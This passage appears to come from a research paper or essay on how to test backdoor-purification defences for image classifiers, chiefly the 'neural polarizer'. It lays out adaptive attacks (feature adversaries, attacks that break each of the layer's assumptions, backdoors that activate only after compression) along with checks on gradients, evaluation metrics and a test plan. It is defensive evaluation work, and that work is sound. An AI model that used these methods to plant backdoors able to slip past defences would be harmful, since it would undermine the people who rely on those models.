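The tester then searches for a changed trigger, once with full access to the model, once with queries alone and once with only copies of it. Each search should start from the original trigger and, separately, from an image without a trigger. When a defence adds layers to an existing model, as a learned purifier does, Carlini and colleagues suggest also computing attacks on the model without those layers and trying them on the defended one. An attacker who published the backdoored model already has everything needed to compute these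 attacks.

Carlini and colleagues also warn against testing a defence only with the attack used to train it. The polarizer trains on five-step PGD with an L2 limit, so testing it with the same attack would probably overstate its robustness. A better test would include patches, warps, random search and an attack that uses only the predicted label.

Tramèr and colleagues describe a simple attack called a feature adversary, which could be especially effective here. The attacker picks a real picture x* from the target class and looks for a small change that gives another picture the same features at some inner layer. Against a purification layer, the attacker would solve

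$$\min_{\|\delta\| \le \rho} \left\| m(x_\Delta + \delta) - m(x^*) \right\|_2$$

where m(x) is the feature map just before the purifier and ρ is the limit on the change. If the two feature maps match exactly, the purifier receives the same input for both pictures and must give both the same label. The attacker needs no copy of the purifier, because the layers that compute m are frozen and the attacker already has their weights. New images and seeds would not help the defender. How close an attacker can get to a match within a realistic limit is an open question, and an attacker who controls the training could prepare the network to make it easier.

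### Checking that the attack works

A failed attack shows that a purifier is strong only if the attack would have succeeded against a weak one. The five signs of obfuscated gradients that Athalye and colleagues listed are a starting point, and later work adds detail to them:

- Success should rise with the attacker's budget and reach 100% without limits. An attacker who controls the training has a second budget, the loss of clean accuracy. If that loss has no limit, they can build a network whose final layer always answers "speed limit", and no purifier placed before that layer can change the answer.
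- Doubling the number of steps should make little difference. If success is still rising, the attack stopped too early.
- Attacks with full access should beat attacks that only send queries, on nearly every picture as well as on average.
- Random guessing should not find anything that the gradient attack missed. Carlini and colleagues suggest trying a few hundred thousand random changes on each of about a hundred pictures.
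- The loss should measure success. Tramèr and colleagues found defences whose designers had optimised a loss that could reach its best value without fooling the model.

The tester can also check the gradients directly. For a small number ε and a random direction v, the loss L should satisfy

$$\frac{L(x + \epsilon v) - L(x - \epsilon v)}{2\epsilon} \approx v \cdot \nabla_x L(x)$$

If ε is 0.001 and the two losses are 1.2004 and 1.1996, the left-hand side is 0.4, and the gradient code should give about the same number. Comparing the two numbers over many pictures and directions might have exposed the kind of coding errors that Kassis and colleagues found in attacks on DiffPure. This comparison cannot detect a gradient that is correct but useless, such as the zero gradient of a rounding step, so the other checks are still needed.

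For a defence that uses randomness, Carlini and colleagues recommend fixing the random choices first. If the attack fails even then, it is probably faulty. Once the attack works, the tester can turn the randomness back on, average gradients over many random draws, and score the resulting attack on new draws.

A new attack also needs to be tested on a defence it ought to beat. Carlini and colleagues suggest using defences that other researchers have already broken, or models made weak on purpose. The polarizer has a weak version, the layer that Zhu and colleagues trained only on clean pictures. It stopped ordinary BadNets triggers, but Blended and LF attacks still worked more than 95% of the time. An adaptive attack that could not get BadNets past this version would be too weak to test the full polarizer.

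Another check is to run the model without the purifier. The planted trigger should then work almost every time. If it works on only half the pictures, a 5% success rate after purification is much less impressive than it looks. The owner also learns from this check what would happen if a colleague left the layer out.

### Clean models as controls

To tell whether a changed trigger used the backdoor or an ordinary weakness, the tester needs to run every attack on four models, with the same images and limits. The four are a clean network and a backdoored one, each with and without a purifier. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) describes a simpler version, which measures attack success and clean accuracy on the backdoored model and a matching clean one.

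The most useful comparison is between the backdoored model and the clean model, both with purifiers. If a search with a small limit fools the backdoored model on 60% of pictures and the clean one on 5%, the backdoor is the likely reason. If the figures are 90% and 88%, the search has found a weakness that the purifier does not fix, but the result shows little about the backdoor. A test should cover a range of limits, because nearly every search succeeds at large ones.

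Testing the clean network with a purifier also shows how much the defence degrades a model that never had a backdoor. Abad and colleagues recommend reporting this because several of the defences they tested noticeably reduced the accuracy of clean models.

### Why averages mislead

Suppose a tester runs five attacks on the same defended model with 100 pictures. The first succeeds on pictures 1 to 4, the second on pictures 5 to 8, and so on. Each attack succeeds on 4% of the pictures, so the average success rate is 4%. But an attacker who can try all five succeeds on 20 pictures, a combined rate of 20%. If all five attacks had succeeded on the same four pictures, the average and combined rates would both be 4%.

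Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend taking the worst case for each input before averaging. For a backdoor with target label T, a set of pictures D and a set of attacks A on the defended model h, this gives

$$\text{worst-case success} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D}\; \max_{a \in A}\; \mathbb{1}\left[h(a(x)) = T\right]$$

As before, 𝟙 counts successes. Carlini and colleagues add that the result is often very close to the success rate of the best single attack, so a tester should usually expect a smaller gap than the one in the example. The measure assumes that the attacker can find out which attack works on a given picture, either by having a copy of the model or by trying several times.

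It does not apply across the rows of a typical results table, because BadNets and Blended come from different networks and an attacker cannot use one network's trigger on another. The attacker does choose which backdoor to plant, so the relevant figure is the worst row. For the polarizer on CIFAR-10, that is Trojan's 6.51%, about four times the average. An attacker who also chose the poisoning rate could do better still with Blended at 40%. That network's clean accuracy before the defence was 91.64%, only about two points below the version with 10% poisoning.

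Averages over attacks are still common. The results in *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025) include one, as do both polarizer papers. All three papers also use the defence effectiveness rating (DER), which combines the fall in attack success with the fall in clean accuracy. In the form that Zhu and colleagues give,

$$\text{DER} = \frac{\max(0, \Delta\text{ASR}) - \max(0, \Delta\text{ACC}) + 1}{2}$$

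where ΔASR and ΔACC are the two falls, as fractions. A defence that reduces attack success from 100% to 10% at no cost in accuracy scores 0.95. So does one that reduces it to 0% and loses ten points of accuracy. An owner might strongly prefer one of these to the other, so a report should always give the two numbers separately.

Clean accuracy is an average over classes. Song, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation*, propose also reporting the largest accuracy loss in any one class. They tested six defences that change a model's weights. One of these, Adversarial Neuron Pruning, cut a BadNets backdoor's success rate on CIFAR-100 to 5.73% and lowered overall accuracy by only 1.91 points, but accuracy on the target class fell by 52 points. Because CIFAR-100 has 100 classes of equal size, that loss lowers overall accuracy by only 0.52 points.

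A test should look for losses in other classes as well as the target class. The target class is an obvious one to check because a defence may block signals that its real members also produce. But in 36 of the 48 combinations of dataset, attack and defence that Song and colleagues report, the target class did not have the largest loss in any run.

They did not test the polarizer, and the main tables in its paper give only overall accuracy. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the layer's average drop in accuracy of 2.2 points could mean a small drop in every class or a 22-point drop in one, which would be much worse for an owner who needs to recognise that class.

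The number of seeds matters too. If a purifier fails for one seed in ten, a test with three seeds will miss the failure 73% of the time, and a test with 30 seeds about 4% of the time. Abad and colleagues ask for the mean and standard deviation over repeated runs. A tester should also report the highest attack success rate, because an attacker who can examine the finished model, or who publishes many backdoored models, can pick the cases where the purifier failed.

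Finally, other people need to be able to repeat the test. When Athalye and colleagues studied defences from ICLR 2018, they spent five times as long rebuilding the defences as attacking them. A purifier's designers should release the exact models they tested, including the backdoored networks and the trained purification layers. They should also report how much computation the attacks used, so readers can judge how hard the attackers tried.

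### A test plan for the neural polarizer

The polarizer is a good candidate for a full test because it trains in under a minute on CIFAR-10. The tester could split the 50,000 training images in half, let the attacker use one half, and draw the defender's 2,500 clean images from the other. The attacker would control the training and know the method and all its settings, but not the defender's images or seeds.

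A reasonable claim to test is that no trigger in the permitted set succeeds more than 10% of the time, the cut-off Song and colleagues used to decide whether a defence had worked. The claim should also limit the loss of clean accuracy, for example to three points overall and ten in any class. For each backdoored network, the tester would train 30 polarizers, which takes less than half an hour.

The attacks should include the rehearsal with copies, the search for changed triggers, and one attack on each of the layer's assumptions:

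| Assumption | Attack |
|---|---|
| A linear filter can separate the trigger's signals from normal ones | Train the network so that triggered pictures and real pictures of the target class have matching features just before the layer |
| PGD finds signals like the trigger's | Add correctly labelled pictures with noisy copies of the trigger, as in *Gradient Shaping* |
| The runner-up class can stand in for the target label | Train the network so that the target label is almost never the runner-up on clean pictures |
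| Perturbations with a norm of up to 3 can represent the trigger | Use white patches from 1 by 1 pixel to 6 by 6 |
| The backdoor is active when the defender trains the layer | Plant a backdoor that appears only after compression |
| The clean images resemble the model's training data | Give the defender pictures of the same classes from another source |

The third attack looks easy and has some evidence behind it. Suppose the network gives a cat picture scores of 8 for "cat", 3 for "dog" and 2 for "plane". The defender's search aims at the runner-up, "dog", so an attacker whose target is "plane" only has to keep the score for "plane" below that of some other wrong label. When Zhu and colleagues aimed every search at a wrong label, the Trojan backdoor survived. The runner-up can change as the layer trains, so the attacker would need to test this on copies. The class-conditional version would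 probably resist this attack because its training does not rely on the runner-up, but testing it requires a separate attack on the choice of filter.

As the patches in the fourth attack get larger, the trigger's norm can quickly exceed the training budget. On a black corner, a single white pixel has a norm of 1.7, a 2 by 2 patch has 3.5, and a 6 by 6 patch has 10.4.

Tests with changed triggers should use Tiny ImageNet as well as CIFAR-10. Clean networks resisted Zhu and colleagues' full-access search better on Tiny ImageNet, so the effect of a backdoor is easier to see. The tester should also remove the purification layer, and run Min and colleagues' retuning attack on both the defended model and a clean one.

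The designers should agree in advance how to read the results:

| Result | Reading |
|---|---|
| The rehearsed backdoor beats the weak version of the layer but stays below 10% on all 30 real ones | Good evidence for the layer against this attacker |
| It works through the attacker's copies but not through the defender's layers | For the layer, as long as the defender's images and seeds stay secret |
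| It works through most of the defender's layers, and the network's clean accuracy looks normal | Against the layer |
| It works only when the network's clean accuracy is too low for a buyer to accept | For the layer |
| Only patches beyond the training budget succeed | For a narrower claim with a limit on trigger size |
| Small changes to the trigger work far better on backdoored networks than on clean ones with the same layer | Against the layer, because the backdoor is still within reach |
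| Changed triggers work equally well on both | Little evidence about the backdoor, though the system is still open to adversarial examples |
| The attacks fail even against the weak version | No conclusion, because the attacks are faulty |

### Cost, endless attacks and unrealistic attackers

The full test is practical for a purifier like the polarizer. Training 20 copies of it takes about 18 minutes on one graphics card, and repeating this 100 times takes about 31 hours, plus the time to adjust the network between rounds. Abad and colleagues' project used up a year's allowance for two accounts on the Dutch national supercomputer, but it compared many defences, some of them on ImageNet. Designers can also save work in other ways. Carlini and colleagues prefer a short table of varied, well-tuned attacks to a long one of similar attacks, and Abad and colleagues propose a public list of baseline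 results so that nobody has to rerun old comparisons. Computation is a more serious obstacle for purifiers of large language models, because planting each backdoor takes so much of it. Their designers could run the full test on a smaller model, but would then have to limit their claim accordingly.

A second objection is that no defence could ever pass, because there is always another attack to try. No list of failed attacks proves a defence secure, but a written threat model excludes many attacks, and designers can decide in advance when to stop, for example when doubling the attacker's computing power no longer raises the success rate on new copies of the purifier. More attacks may not be needed anyway, since the ones Tramèr and colleagues used to break thirteen defences were consistently simpler than those the defences' designers had tried. Other researchers can continue testing if the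 models are public, although in 2019 Carlini and colleagues counted only one paper re-evaluating defences for every ten that proposed them.

The third objection is that real attackers know less than the ones in these tests. This is somewhat persuasive for attacks that need the finished model's weights, since the operator of a camera system has no reason to share them. A defence that fails only against an attacker who has the weights may still be worth using, and papers should report results separately for each level of knowledge so that owners can decide whether to use it. The objection is much less persuasive for the rehearsal with copies, which takes only the purifier's public training code, a few thousand ordinary pictures and a graphics card.
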